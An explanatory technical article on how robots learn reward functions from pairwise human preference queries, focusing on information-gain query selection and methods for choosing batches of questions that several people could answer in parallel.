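# Learning a robot's reward from several people at once: batch preference queries and the assumption of shared preferences

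## How does a robot learn from comparisons, and why must each question usually wait for the last answer?

Preference-based reward learning methods let a robot work out what a person wants from their choices between pairs of movements. The robot shows two short clips of itself, and the person picks the one they like better. After a few dozen choices, the robot has an estimate of how much the person cares about speed, safety and whatever else matters in the task. Researchers have tried this mostly on robot arms reaching around obstacles and on simulated cars in traffic. Usually one person answers all the questions. Several people could share the work if they want much the same thing from the robot, but the standard method makes that hard because it waits for each answer before choosing the next question.

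The robot estimates a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every behaviour so that a planning program can search for the behaviour with the highest number. Engineers often write these rules by hand, which can produce strange behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated car that was rewarded for high speed and learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road. Because of problems like this, researchers want to learn the rule from people.

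### Why ask for comparisons?

People can probably give only imprecise scores for a robot's behavior, though scores are the obvious thing to ask for. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab give the example of watching a robot grasp an object and rating the grasp from 0 to 10.

Another option is for the person to show the robot what to do, but this works badly when the robot has many joints. Palan and colleagues had 15 people steer a robot arm from a keyboard, and many struggled; one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot". A person's behaviour may also differ from what they want of a machine. Palan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people did not want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they did.

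Answering comparison questions takes less physical effort than guiding a robot arm by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people who answered comparison questions gave physical demand an average rating of 3.8 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 31.7 for people who guided the arm. Each group had only twelve members, and overall workload did not differ reliably between them.

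A comparison gives the robot less information than a demonstration. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration reveals what the person does at every moment, whereas a comparison reveals one choice. The answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit, so a robot that chooses its questions carelessly will need a great many answers. Most of the mathematics below is meant to avoid that.

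### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of robot states and actions, which describe where the robot was and what it did at each step. A preference query asks a person which of two trajectories, A or B, they prefer.

A full trajectory contains far too many numbers to learn from directly, so designers summarise it in a short feature vector φ(ξ). In the driving simulator that Palan and colleagues used, the features were the car's distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance to other vehicles. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

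R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

The reward weights w are the only unknown. A large positive weight on distance to other vehicles describes someone who wants plenty of room, and a weight near zero describes someone who does not mind being close. The formula is a strong simplification. If the designers leave out a feature that people care about, the robot cannot learn how much it matters to them, however many questions they answer.

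Doubling every weight in w doesn't change which of two trajectories is preferred. Like most work of this kind, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) therefore restricts w to length 1 or less. The robot mainly has to find the direction of w.

### A model of how people answer

A perfectly consistent person would choose A whenever R(A) is greater than R(B). Real people waver, above all when the two clips are nearly as good as each other. The usual model gives each option a chance that grows with the exponential of its reward:

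P(A | w) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(R(A)) leaves 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]. Both rewards are weighted sums with the same weights, so their difference depends only on the difference between the two feature vectors. Call that difference ψ = φ(A) − φ(B). Then

P(A | w) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w · ψ)]

This is the logistic curve. When w · ψ is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either clip. When it is large and positive, they almost always choose A. The model uses no information about a query except ψ, so two pairs of clips that look very different count as the same question if they have the same ψ.

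Many authors multiply w · ψ by a number β, which sets the noise level. A higher β describes a person who makes fewer errors. The examples below use β = 1.

### One update, with numbers

The robot keeps a probability distribution over possible values of the weights w, called its belief, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer.

In a simple example, a delivery robot's reward depends on two features, speed and clearance from obstacles, and only two weight vectors are possible. A hurried person has w = (0.9, 0.3) and a cautious person has w = (0.3, 0.9). The robot gives each vector a probability of 0.5 before asking any questions.

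The robot now shows trajectory A, with speed 4 and clearance 1, and trajectory B, with speed 2 and clearance 3. The difference, A minus B, is ψ = (2, −2). For the hurried person, w · ψ = 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.2, so the logistic curve gives a 0.77 probability of choosing A. For the cautious person, w · ψ = −1.2, so the probability is 0.23.

The person chooses A. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed answer and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

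- hurried: 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.385, which becomes 0.77
- cautious: 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.115, which becomes 0.23

One answer has moved the robot from even odds to better than three to one in favor of the hurried hypothesis. A second question with the same ψ and the same answer would raise the probability of that hypothesis to about 0.92. If the person chose B the second time, both hypotheses would return to 0.5. The model allows for occasional mistakes, so a contradictory answer weakens a hypothesis without ruling it out.

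### Which question is worth asking?

An active learner is a program that picks its own questions. To do so it needs a way to score a question before anyone has answered it, and the usual score is information gain: the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about w. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, H, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. In symbols,

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

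where E is the average over the answers that the robot expects. In the example, the belief starts at one bit. After either answer it stands at 0.77 against 0.23, which has an entropy of 0.78 bits, so the question is worth 0.22 bits.

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, made good use of it:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

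The term H(answer) measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The term E[H(answer | w)] measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the weights the robot considers possible. A good question has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give confidently. This happens when the robot's belief is split between weights under which the person would clearly choose A and weights under which they would clearly choose B.

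As an example, the table shows scores for four questions for the delivery robot, all calculated from the starting belief of 0.5 and 0.5. The volume removal column gives the score under an older criterion.

| Query | ψ | P(A) if hurried | P(A) if cautious | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A somewhat faster, B somewhat safer | (2, −2) | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
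| A much faster, B much safer | (6, −6) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| A faster and safer | (2, 2) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| A and B identical | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If clip A is both faster and safer than the other clip, a person in a hurry and a cautious person will both choose it, so the robot can't tell from the answer which kind of person it is asking. If the two clips are identical, the robot can't predict the answer, but it also learns nothing from it, because the person has no reason to prefer either clip.

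The number of questions this selection saves depends on the task. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which the learner reached 10% error in predicting preferences after 958 random questions, 563 questions chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a newer criterion.

### The older criterion and its flaw

Work on robots that design their own comparison questions in this way goes back to *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which scored questions by volume removal. The robot's belief can be pictured as a cloud of possible weight vectors w. Each answer shrinks the parts of the cloud where that answer was unlikely, and the robot looks for the question that would remove the most even if the person gives the less helpful answer. For two options A and B, the score is the smaller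 of E[1 − P(A | w)] and E[1 − P(B | w)], and it can never exceed one half.

The table shows the flaw in volume removal, which gives its top score of 0.50 both to the most useful question and to a pair of identical clips. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a query made of identical trajectories is always optimal under this criterion. They also gave a more realistic example, in which a robot is learning how fast to move and starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. To cut the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, two speeds that nobody can tell apart.

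Volume removal had nonetheless worked reasonably well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search programs repeatedly getting stuck at imperfect solutions, which happened to be more informative than the perfect one.

The same team then compared the two criteria on 100 simulated users in each of four simulated tasks, and information gain learned faster in all four. They also ran a study with 15 people on two of the simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions of each kind in shuffled order and found the ones chosen by information gain easier. These samples are small, but the mathematical objection does not depend on them. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh adopted information gain in 2024, and Merker and colleagues still use it as the standard baseline. Information gain also has a weakness, which the 2019 paper acknowledges. The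 robot uses the logistic model to judge what a person will find easy, so it chooses questions badly if the model doesn't fit that person.

### Why the person waits

The robot repeatedly picks a query, shows the clips, records the answer, and updates its belief before picking the next query. *CRED* (2026), which also varies the robot's surroundings, uses the same cycle. Planning the best whole series of questions in advance would take too much computation for problems of realistic size, so the robot chooses only the next question. Bıyık and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, a robot that works this way still gets at least 90% of the information in the best series if it asks about 2.3 times as many questions.

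After each answer, the person has to wait while the robot computes the next question. The updated belief has no convenient formula, so the robot has to draw a fresh sample of weight vectors from it. The experiments in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used samples of 1,000 vectors. The robot must then search for a starting state and two sequences of actions, one per clip, that score best against this sample.

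In the study by Palan and colleagues, each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Each participant answered 15 questions, so they waited about eleven minutes in total. Several complained about the delay, and one wrote, "I wish it was faster to generate the preference [queries]." The system combined one demonstration with the comparison questions. Participants preferred it to one that learned from demonstrations alone, but they did not rate it as easier to use. Palan and colleagues did not measure how much the delay affected the ease-of-use ratings, though the comments suggest it played a part.

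Faster computation helps with this complaint. The robot can choose each pair of clips from a stock prepared beforehand instead of generating it from scratch; Bıyık and colleagues used 500,000 ready-made queries in 2019. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) replaced the repeated sampling with a quick, direct update, which also let them apply information gain to rewards computed by neural networks and not just to weighted sums. Re-sampling the belief after every answer is still tolerable when one person teaches one robot, and Merker and colleagues did so in a study with twelve people.

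Each question depends on the answer before it, however fast the robot works. Zhou and Biyik call active learning sequential by nature. For the delivery robot, the best eighth question depends on the robot's belief after the seventh answer, so until that answer arrives, the robot has nothing new to ask a second person who is willing to help. While the first person is thinking, it could prepare a next question for either reply, but the number of cases doubles at every step, and ten questions ahead there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers. Even then, the second person could not start on question nine, because the right ninth question would still depend on the first person's answer to question eight.

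In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh proposed relaxing this dependence by having the robot choose several questions together, before any of them is answered. The person then waits once per batch instead of once per question, and the questions in a batch can go to different people at the same time. But the robot must choose the last question in a batch with no more information than it had when it chose the first.

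## How does a robot choose a whole batch of questions at once?

A robot that asks one question at a time looks for the question with the highest information gain. A robot that prepares a batch needs the set of k questions whose answers, taken together, will teach it the most about the reward weights w. In 2024 Biyik and colleagues wrote this goal as

joint information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer 1, …, answer k)]

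This is the single-question formula with k answers in place of one. The robot hasn't seen any of the answers yet, so the average E covers every possible combination of them.

As with a single question, there is a second way to write the same quantity:

joint information gain = H(answer 1, …, answer k) − E[H(answer 1 | w)] − … − E[H(answer k | w)]

The terms after the first add up across questions, because in the model an answer depends only on w and on chance. The first term does not. If the robot can partly guess the second answer from the first, their combined uncertainty is less than the sum of their separate uncertainties. So a batch's information gain is the sum of its questions' individual gains, minus any information the answers repeat.

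### Why the best questions are often near copies

A small change in ψ, the difference between the two clips' feature vectors, changes the information gain only slightly. The best query therefore has close neighbours that score almost as well. If the robot takes the k queries with the highest individual scores, it may end up with the best query and several of its neighbours.

Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether a person likes it to move fast or slowly, or to pass them on the left or the right. The first feature is speed and the second is how far to the left it passes. Four weight vectors are possible, (0.7, 0.7), (0.7, −0.7), (−0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, −0.7), and the robot gives each a probability of 0.25, so its belief has an entropy of two bits. It has five candidate queries and wants to ask two.

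| Query | How clip A differs from clip B | ψ | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | much faster | (4, 0) | 0.68 |
| Q2 | much faster | (3.9, 0) | 0.67 |
| Q3 | much faster | (3.7, 0) | 0.63 |
| Q4 | much further left | (0, 3.5) | 0.60 |
| Q5 | slightly further left | (0, 0.5) | 0.02 |

Q1 and Q2 have the two highest scores, and both ask about speed. Their separate gains add up to 1.35 bits, but their joint gain is only 0.86 bits. After Q1, the answer to Q2 adds only about 0.17 bits, because it is useful only for catching a mistake in the first answer. The joint gain of Q1 and Q4 is 1.28 bits, which equals the sum of their separate gains, because this robot can't infer which side someone prefers from their taste in speed.

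### Why the robot can't just try every batch

With five queries there are only ten possible batches of two, and the robot could score them all. Real tasks have a continuous range of starting states and actions, so the number of possible queries is infinite. A program searching that range tends to return the same query repeatedly. Biyik and colleagues therefore drew 500,000 random trajectory pairs and chose batches from them.

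The pool is still far too large for an exhaustive search, so the robot first scores each query on its own and keeps the N best. In the experiments, N was 200, twenty times the batch size of 10. But there are still about 2.25 × 10^16 ways to choose 10 queries from 200. A computer that scored a million batches per second would need about 700 years to try them all, and the robot needs a new batch every round.

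The cut to N queries can remove useful variety because it scores each query separately. If the robot in the example kept its three best queries, it would have Q1, Q2 and Q3, and no later step could bring back the question about sides. Keeping 200 of 500,000 queries discards 99.96% of the pool, so choosing carefully among the remaining 200 helps only if they still differ from one another.

### Four quick methods

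In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh proposed four ways to pick the batch from the reduced set. All four use each query's individual score instead of computing the joint information gain, and all but the simplest also use the distances between the ψ vectors.

Greedy selection takes the k queries with the highest individual scores. This would be the right choice if the answers never overlapped. In the example it picks Q1 and Q2.

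Medoid selection groups the queries into k clusters of similar ψ vectors and takes the medoid of each, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. It doesn't use the cluster's average because an average of several ψ vectors may not match any pair of movements the robot can make. If the example robot first drops Q5 and then forms two clusters, one contains Q1, Q2 and Q3 and the other contains only Q4. The medoid of the first cluster is Q2, so the batch is Q2 and Q4, which is a good batch even though it leaves out the best single query.

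Medoids sit in the middle of their clusters, so they are closer together than they need to be. Boundary medoid selection first keeps only the queries whose ψ vectors lie on the convex hull of the cloud, the surface formed by a skin stretched tightly around it. It then clusters these queries and takes the medoids as before.

In successive elimination, the robot finds the two queries whose ψ vectors are closest together, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until k are left. In the example, once Q5 is gone, the closest pair is Q1 and Q2, so the robot deletes Q2. The next closest pair is Q1 and Q3, so it deletes Q3. This leaves Q1 and Q4, the best possible pair. The highest-scoring query always survives because each step deletes the lower-scoring query of a pair.

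### The determinantal point process

These rules treat information and variety in separate steps. In 2024 Biyik and colleagues added a method that combines them in one number. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets of a collection that favours varied subsets. It works from a square table of numbers, the kernel L, with one row and one column for each query. The probability of a batch A is proportional to the determinant of L_A, the part of the table that contains only the rows and columns of the queries in A:

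P(A) ∝ det(L_A)

For a batch of two queries i and j, the determinant is L_ii L_jj − L_ij². L_ii and L_jj measure how good each query is, and L_ij measures how much the two have in common, so a batch scores well if its queries are good and have little in common. Geometrically, each query is an arrow and the determinant is the squared area or volume that the arrows span, so even two long arrows span almost no area if they point in nearly the same direction.

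To build the kernel, the robot first computes the similarity of every two queries:

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

Identical queries have a similarity of 1, and queries far apart have a similarity close to 0. The length σ sets how far apart counts as far. In the experiments it was the expected distance between the two nearest of k points scattered at random over a unit cube with one dimension per feature. The robot then multiplies each similarity by the two queries' information gains, q_i and q_j:

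L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j

For two queries, the determinant is q_i² q_j² (1 − S_ij²). The q terms make it larger for more informative queries, and the term in brackets falls to zero as the two queries become identical. In the full version, the q terms have an exponent that a designer can raise to give information more weight relative to variety. The exponent was 1 in the experiments.

The robot looks for the mode of this distribution, the batch with the largest determinant, rather than drawing a batch at random. It starts with the best single query, then repeatedly adds whichever query makes the determinant of the growing batch largest. This procedure is also greedy, but unlike greedy selection, it checks each candidate against the queries already in the batch. With σ = 1 in the example, the first pick is Q1, and the table shows the options for the second.

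| Second query, after Q1 | Sum of separate gains (bits) | Joint gain (bits) | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| Q3 | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| Q4 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.168 |
| Q5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.0002 |

The determinant and the joint gain are both highest for Q4, but the sum of separate gains, which greedy selection uses, is highest for Q2. Q5 is very different from Q1 but comes last in every column because people can barely answer it. The determinant is only a substitute for joint information and can put questions in the wrong order. It is eight times as high for Q3 as for Q2, although the robot would learn slightly more from Q2.

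The kernel also wrongly rates a question as very different from a copy with clips A and B swapped. The swap doesn't change the question, but it turns ψ into −ψ, which is far from ψ. If the pool in the example contained a swapped copy of Q1, the determinant for Q1 and its copy would be 0.22, and the robot would choose the copy over Q4. Successive elimination and the medoid methods use the same distances, so they can have the same problem.

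Finding the exact mode is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large collections. The step-by-step search has only a loose guarantee, which gets worse quickly as k grows. The appendix of the 2024 article describes a slower algorithm that always finds a batch whose determinant is within a factor of e^k of the best. For k = 10 that factor is about 22,000, so a batch can meet the guarantee and still be far from the best. In trials with 200 random queries, the slower algorithm did at least as well as the step-by-step search in 93% of runs with k = 3 and 97% with k = 20. Biyik and colleagues still used the step-by-step search in their experiments because the slower algorithm takes much longer for large batches.

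### Which method learned fastest?

The 2024 article compares the methods on five simulated tasks. In Fetch, a robot arm reaches for an object near an obstacle. In Driver, a car shares a road with another vehicle. The task in Tosser is to throw a capsule towards one of two baskets, in Lunar Lander to land a spacecraft on a pad, and in Swimmer to move a jointed body through liquid. Lunar Lander has six features, and the others have three or four.

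For each task, the researchers built a pool of 500,000 queries from random actions. Few of the clips in these queries would show the task done well, but the robot can learn the right weights by comparing bad attempts, as long as the clips differ in all the features that matter. The researchers then drew 100 random weight vectors to represent 100 users, and each method had to recover every vector. With batches of k = 10 questions, the robot asked each user six batches, or 60 questions, except in Lunar Lander, where it asked nine batches.

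The simulated users always chose the clip with the higher reward, but the robot still allowed for mistakes when it updated its belief. After each batch, the researchers computed the cosine score between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They compared methods by the area under the curve of this score, which depends on how early the estimate gets close to the true weights as well as how close it finishes. Every method was tested on the same 100 users, so the researchers could use a paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) to check whether one method consistently beat another.

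The researchers also ran simulated annealing, a general search method that repeatedly changes a candidate batch at random and mostly keeps the changes that help. It optimized the joint information gain directly, but they stopped it once it had run as long as the slowest of their own methods.

| Rank | Method | Result against the method ranked next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP | better in four tasks (p < 0.005), worse in Lunar Lander |
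| 2 | Successive elimination | better in four tasks (p < 0.005), about equal in Driver |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | better in four tasks (p < 0.05 in Fetch, p < 0.005 in the others), worse in Swimmer (p < 0.05) |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | better in all five tasks (p < 0.005) |
| 5 | Medoids | better in four tasks (p < 0.005), about equal in Lunar Lander |
| 6 | Greedy selection | |

Greedy selection came last, so asking near-identical questions does seem wasteful in practice. More surprisingly, simulated annealing lost to two simpler methods that never compute the joint information gain. It had the right objective but, unlike those methods, didn't have time to finish, because there were so many batches to search.

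In Lunar Lander, successive elimination beat the DPP. The rule for setting σ may work less well with six features than with three or four, but this is a guess. Successive elimination has the practical advantage of not needing σ to be set.

The p-values show that the order holds across many users, but they don't show that the gaps are large. Testing with noiseless users may also favour the methods that seek variety. When people make mistakes, asking nearly the same question twice is less wasteful, because the second answer can correct the first. There is some evidence that the order holds with noise too. In 2018 Bıyık and Sadigh tested their four methods on an artificial system with simulated users who made errors, and the order from worst to best was again greedy selection, medoids, boundary medoids and successive elimination. That test had only ten runs, and some of the differences between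 neighbouring methods were not significant.

The evidence that the DPP is best comes entirely from simulated users, because neither article compares the methods on people. Ten people took part in the 2024 user study, but they answered batches that successive elimination had chosen with the older volume removal score.

### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

Bıyık and Sadigh also proved a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination. They compared a robot that asks batches of k questions with the best possible adaptive strategy, which chooses each question after seeing all earlier answers. If the batch robot asks k ln(1/ε) times as many questions, the answers will rule out at least 1 − ε times as much of the robot's belief as they would under the best strategy. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 23 times as many questions are enough to rule out at least 90% as much.

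The proof has three steps:

1. Both methods always keep the best single query in the batch. Greedy selection takes it first, and successive elimination never deletes it.
2. Sadigh and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that a robot that asks only the best query each time removes 1 − ε times as much volume as the best strategy after ln(1/ε) times as many questions.
3. The other k − 1 questions in the batch remove some volume or none. The proof assumes the worst, that they remove none, so the robot needs k times as many questions as before.

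The guarantee therefore covers even a robot that asks ten questions and discards nine of the answers. It can't be used to tell a good batch from a bad one, and it applies equally to greedy selection, the worst method in the simulations, and successive elimination, one of the best. It doesn't cover the two medoid methods because they can drop the best query, as medoid selection did in the example.

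The theorem also rests on three idealisations. It assumes that the best query in the random pool is the best of all possible queries. It assumes that people make errors exactly as the logistic model predicts, and it does not account for the robot's shortcut for computing that model. Nor does it account for errors from representing the belief with a sample of weight vectors or from imperfect searches for the best query.

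A more serious problem is that the theorem is stated in terms of removed volume, which even a question comparing two identical clips can maximise. A robot could therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions by asking questions that teach it nothing about w.

The 2024 article, which uses information gain, has no convergence theorem; its only theorem is the e^k result about approximating the DPP's mode. The first step of the 2018 proof would also work for the DPP method, because the method's step-by-step search always starts with the best single query. But like the 2018 proof, such a proof would not count any benefit from the other nine questions, which are the reason for using a DPP.

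### Newer methods: measuring variety by direction

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also use determinants, but they build them from the ψ vectors directly. They come from the statistics of experimental design, where a D-optimal design is the set of measurements that makes the determinant of an information matrix largest. In a simple version the matrix is

V = λI + ψ_1 ψ_1ᵀ + … + ψ_k ψ_kᵀ

Here ψψᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries of ψ, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that stands for what the robot knows before the round. A large determinant means the batch tests the weights in many directions.

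Swapping the two clips doesn't change this matrix, because the minus signs cancel. A reversed copy of Q1 therefore counts as a duplicate. For the four pairs in the example, with λ = 1, the determinants are 32 for Q2, 31 for Q3, 225 for Q4 and 21 for Q5. This is the same order as the joint information gain, so the matrix avoids the DPP's mistake over Q2 and Q3, though one small example can't show that it does so in general.

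*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses this design in a robot that learns the task and the reward at the same time. The robot collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them until the determinant has grown by a fixed factor, 1 + C. It then picks the most useful pairs one by one, stopping early if a smaller batch already gives as much information as asking about every pair, and sends the whole batch out for comparison at once. The batch size can therefore vary, which Biyik and colleagues had suggested as future work.

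They also proved a guarantee that is much stronger in one respect than the one from 2018. It limits regret, the total reward the robot loses while learning. Working in batches raises this limit by only a constant factor, √(1 + C), however large the batches become, whereas the 2018 guarantee weakens in proportion to the batch size. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newer one limits lost reward and assumes that the robot can solve any ordinary learning task it sets itself.

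Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a computer program answering the questions. Of the three versions they tested, the one with optimal design reached the highest reward and needed far fewer comparisons. They believe theirs is the first method to allow parallel queries in online preference-based reinforcement learning. That can be true only for robots that learn a behaviour as they go, since Bıyık and Sadigh had proposed parallel answering for reward learning seven years earlier.

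The widest comparison of batch methods comes from research on language models. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested eight selection methods on two sets of conversations with three models. Their version of the D-optimal design multiplies each ψψᵀ by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current estimate of the chance that a person picks A. This factor is largest when p is one half, so it steers the batch away from questions with an obvious answer. Their reward models are neural networks, so they used the numbers in the network's last layer as features.

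The D-optimal methods learned better and more steadily than the rest, including BatchBALD, a general-purpose method that tries to maximise the joint information gain directly. Shen and colleagues suspect that BatchBALD does worse because it must represent uncertainty about the whole network, while their method deals only with the last layer. If so, the result reflects the difficulty of estimating uncertainty in a large network more than the merits of the objective, and it may not carry over to a robot with four features. The tests also used other reward models in place of people.

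The p(1 − p) factor may matter more as learning goes on. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compared methods that chose batches of 50 pairs of chatbot replies. A D-optimal design without this factor learned quickly at first and then stalled, because it never used the answers it had collected to choose the next pairs. A method that chose the pairs whose answers were hardest for the model to predict started slowly and caught up later. The paper's new method beat both.

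### Does careful selection always pay?

Two other recent papers cast doubt on how much selection helps. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a simulated test in which the learner either asked about random pairs of clips or picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Picking uncertain pairs brought only a modest improvement, and the length of the clips mattered more. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares random pairs with a two-stage, uncertainty-based choice for language models and finds that the random pairs are hard to beat.

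Both works tested rules that score each pair separately and take the highest-scoring ones, so a batch could fill up with near copies. The method in *LEMUR* also scores only how unsure the learner is about the answer, which makes a pair of identical clips look ideal. These results are a reason to be cautious about greedy selection, but they don't show whether a DPP or a D-optimal design would have done better. Still, random choice needs no scoring and avoids most near copies by chance, so anyone who proposes a cleverer method should compare it with random questions.

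Other researchers have worked on whether people can answer the questions. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a method for robot manipulation that picks pairs of clips with visibly different motion. In its experiments, the robot needed fewer answers to learn than with rival methods. *CLARIFY* (2025) starts from the fact that people skip questions when they can't tell the clips apart. Each skipped question reduces a batch's k answers by one, and the robot detects this only after the round ends.

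In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) also treat answers about very dissimilar pairs as unreliable, since people may struggle to compare two things that have little in common. The logistic model instead predicts that a bigger difference in reward always makes the choice easier. If Nadagouda and colleagues are right, a robot that relies on the logistic model will overestimate the value of some questions that compare very dissimilar options. Their method adjusts the model for this and builds each question from scratch instead of picking it from a pool. They also have a version for fixed pools, so a robot could in principle use the adjusted scores as the q values in a DPP.

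## What is gained when several people answer a batch at the same time?

Batches can save time in two ways. The robot computes less per question, which helps even if one person answers everything, and several people can answer at the same time. Researchers have measured the first saving but have so far only argued for the second.

### Less computation per question

Bıyık and Sadigh in 2018 and Biyik and colleagues in 2024 both measured the average time the robot took to generate one question. For batches, the 2024 figures are the time taken to generate a batch of ten questions, divided by ten. The table gives all times in seconds per question.

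| Task | 2018, one at a time | 2018, in batches | 2024, one at a time | 2024, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79 | 5 to 6 | 36 | about 3 |
| Tosser | 149 | about 4 | 46 | about 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 177 | about 4 | 69 | about 3 |
| Swimmer | 189 | about 4 | 146 | about 3 |
| Mountain Car | 96 | about 4 | not tested | not tested |
| Fetch | not tested | not tested | too slow to measure | 3 to 4 |

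In 2024, preparing a batch of ten questions took the robot about 30 to 40 seconds. In Driver, it had previously needed about that long to prepare one question.

Both teams acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the batch methods picked from 500,000 ready-made questions while the one-at-a-time method searched through all possible starting states and actions. The researchers argue that the batch methods would still do better in a fair comparison, because a robot that asks one question at a time has to draw a new sample of weight vectors after every answer.

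They are probably right, but the saving would be smaller than in the table. A robot that picked single questions from the same pool would do nearly as much work for each question as a batch robot does for ten, because it would still have to sample its belief and score the pool. Greedy selection does little else, and it took just under 30 seconds per batch in Driver. Batches of ten should therefore cut the time per question by a factor of about ten. The table shows a factor of 11 for Driver but about 45 for Swimmer, and most of that difference probably comes from the harder search.

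Biyik and colleagues did not run this fairer comparison because they considered choosing one question at a time from the pool too slow. But *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes user studies in which the program looped over a pool of that size for each question, so people can evidently tolerate the wait.

The 2024 article also plots learning against time for the first four minutes, and the DPP method is clearly ahead. In Driver, four minutes is enough to generate about 70 questions in batches but only six or seven one at a time. However, the simulated users answer instantly. If a real person needs 15 seconds per answer, a Driver question takes about 51 seconds one at a time and 18 seconds in a batch. Batching's speed advantage then falls from elevenfold to less than threefold, because answering takes up most of the 18 seconds.

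The first saving also matters more when the robot takes longer to update what it has learned. Biyik and colleagues point out that batches help with models that are slow to retrain, such as Gaussian processes, which can represent rewards that are not simple weighted sums. Zhou and Biyik's quick update learns from only the newest answer, and it trained about five times as fast as a common method that trains several neural networks. As updates get faster, batches help a single person less, and the main remaining reason to use them is that several people can answer at once.

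### What larger batches cost

The robot chooses the tenth question in a batch before it has the answers to the first nine, so it will ask some questions that those answers would have made unnecessary.

Suppose the delivery robot is learning the ratio between a person's weight on speed and their weight on clearance. There are 16 possible values, all equally likely, and the person makes no mistakes. The robot can test whether the ratio is above or below any value by adjusting how much faster clip A is and how much more clearance clip B has.

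A robot that asks one question at a time can halve the 16 possible values with each answer, so it needs four questions. With a batch of three, it can divide the values into four groups of four, and the answers show which group contains the right one. A second batch of three then finds the exact value. To finish in a single round, the robot has to test all 15 boundaries between neighbouring values.

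| Questions per batch | Rounds | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 15 | 1 | 15 |

Three people can halve the number of rounds one person needs, but they give 50% more answers in total. Going from three people to fifteen saves only one more round and requires nine more answers.

Batches waste fewer questions when the robot has several separate things to learn. If the robot had to learn three ratios between feature weights, and each took four questions, it could ask one question about each ratio in every batch and finish in four rounds. It would ask 12 questions in total, the same number as if it asked them one at a time. The Driver task has three ratios to learn, because it has four features and only the direction of the weights matters. A batch of ten must therefore contain several questions about the same ratio.

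Both teams tested the effect of batch size in simulation. Bıyık and Sadigh used successive elimination on an artificial system in which the robot's controls set the features directly, and averaged ten runs. Biyik and colleagues used the DPP method on Driver and averaged 100 runs. Both report that larger batches reduce the computing time per question, but that the robot then needs more questions to learn the weights equally well. These experiments give a much more realistic estimate of the number of extra questions than the 2018 convergence theorem does.

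On the artificial system, the one-at-a-time robot also learned more per question than any batch method, and random questions did worst. In Lunar Lander and Tosser, the one-at-a-time robot did poorly. The paper attributes this to the robot's search through continuous actions, so those two results are weak evidence about batching itself.

Evidence from image labelling suggests that asking questions in batches can slow learning only slightly. Haas, Wang and colleagues (2015) built *CLAMShell*, a system for collecting labels quickly from paid online workers, and found no significant link between batch size and learning speed for batches of 10 to 40. Their images had hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so there may have been enough to learn that the questions in a batch rarely repeated each other. Questions for a robot with only four features may repeat each other more often.

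Both robot papers suggest starting with small batches and making them larger over time, because the robot learns the most from the first few answers. But small batches limit how many people can answer in parallel. If ten people are available and the first batch has two questions, eight of them have nothing to do.

### A timing example

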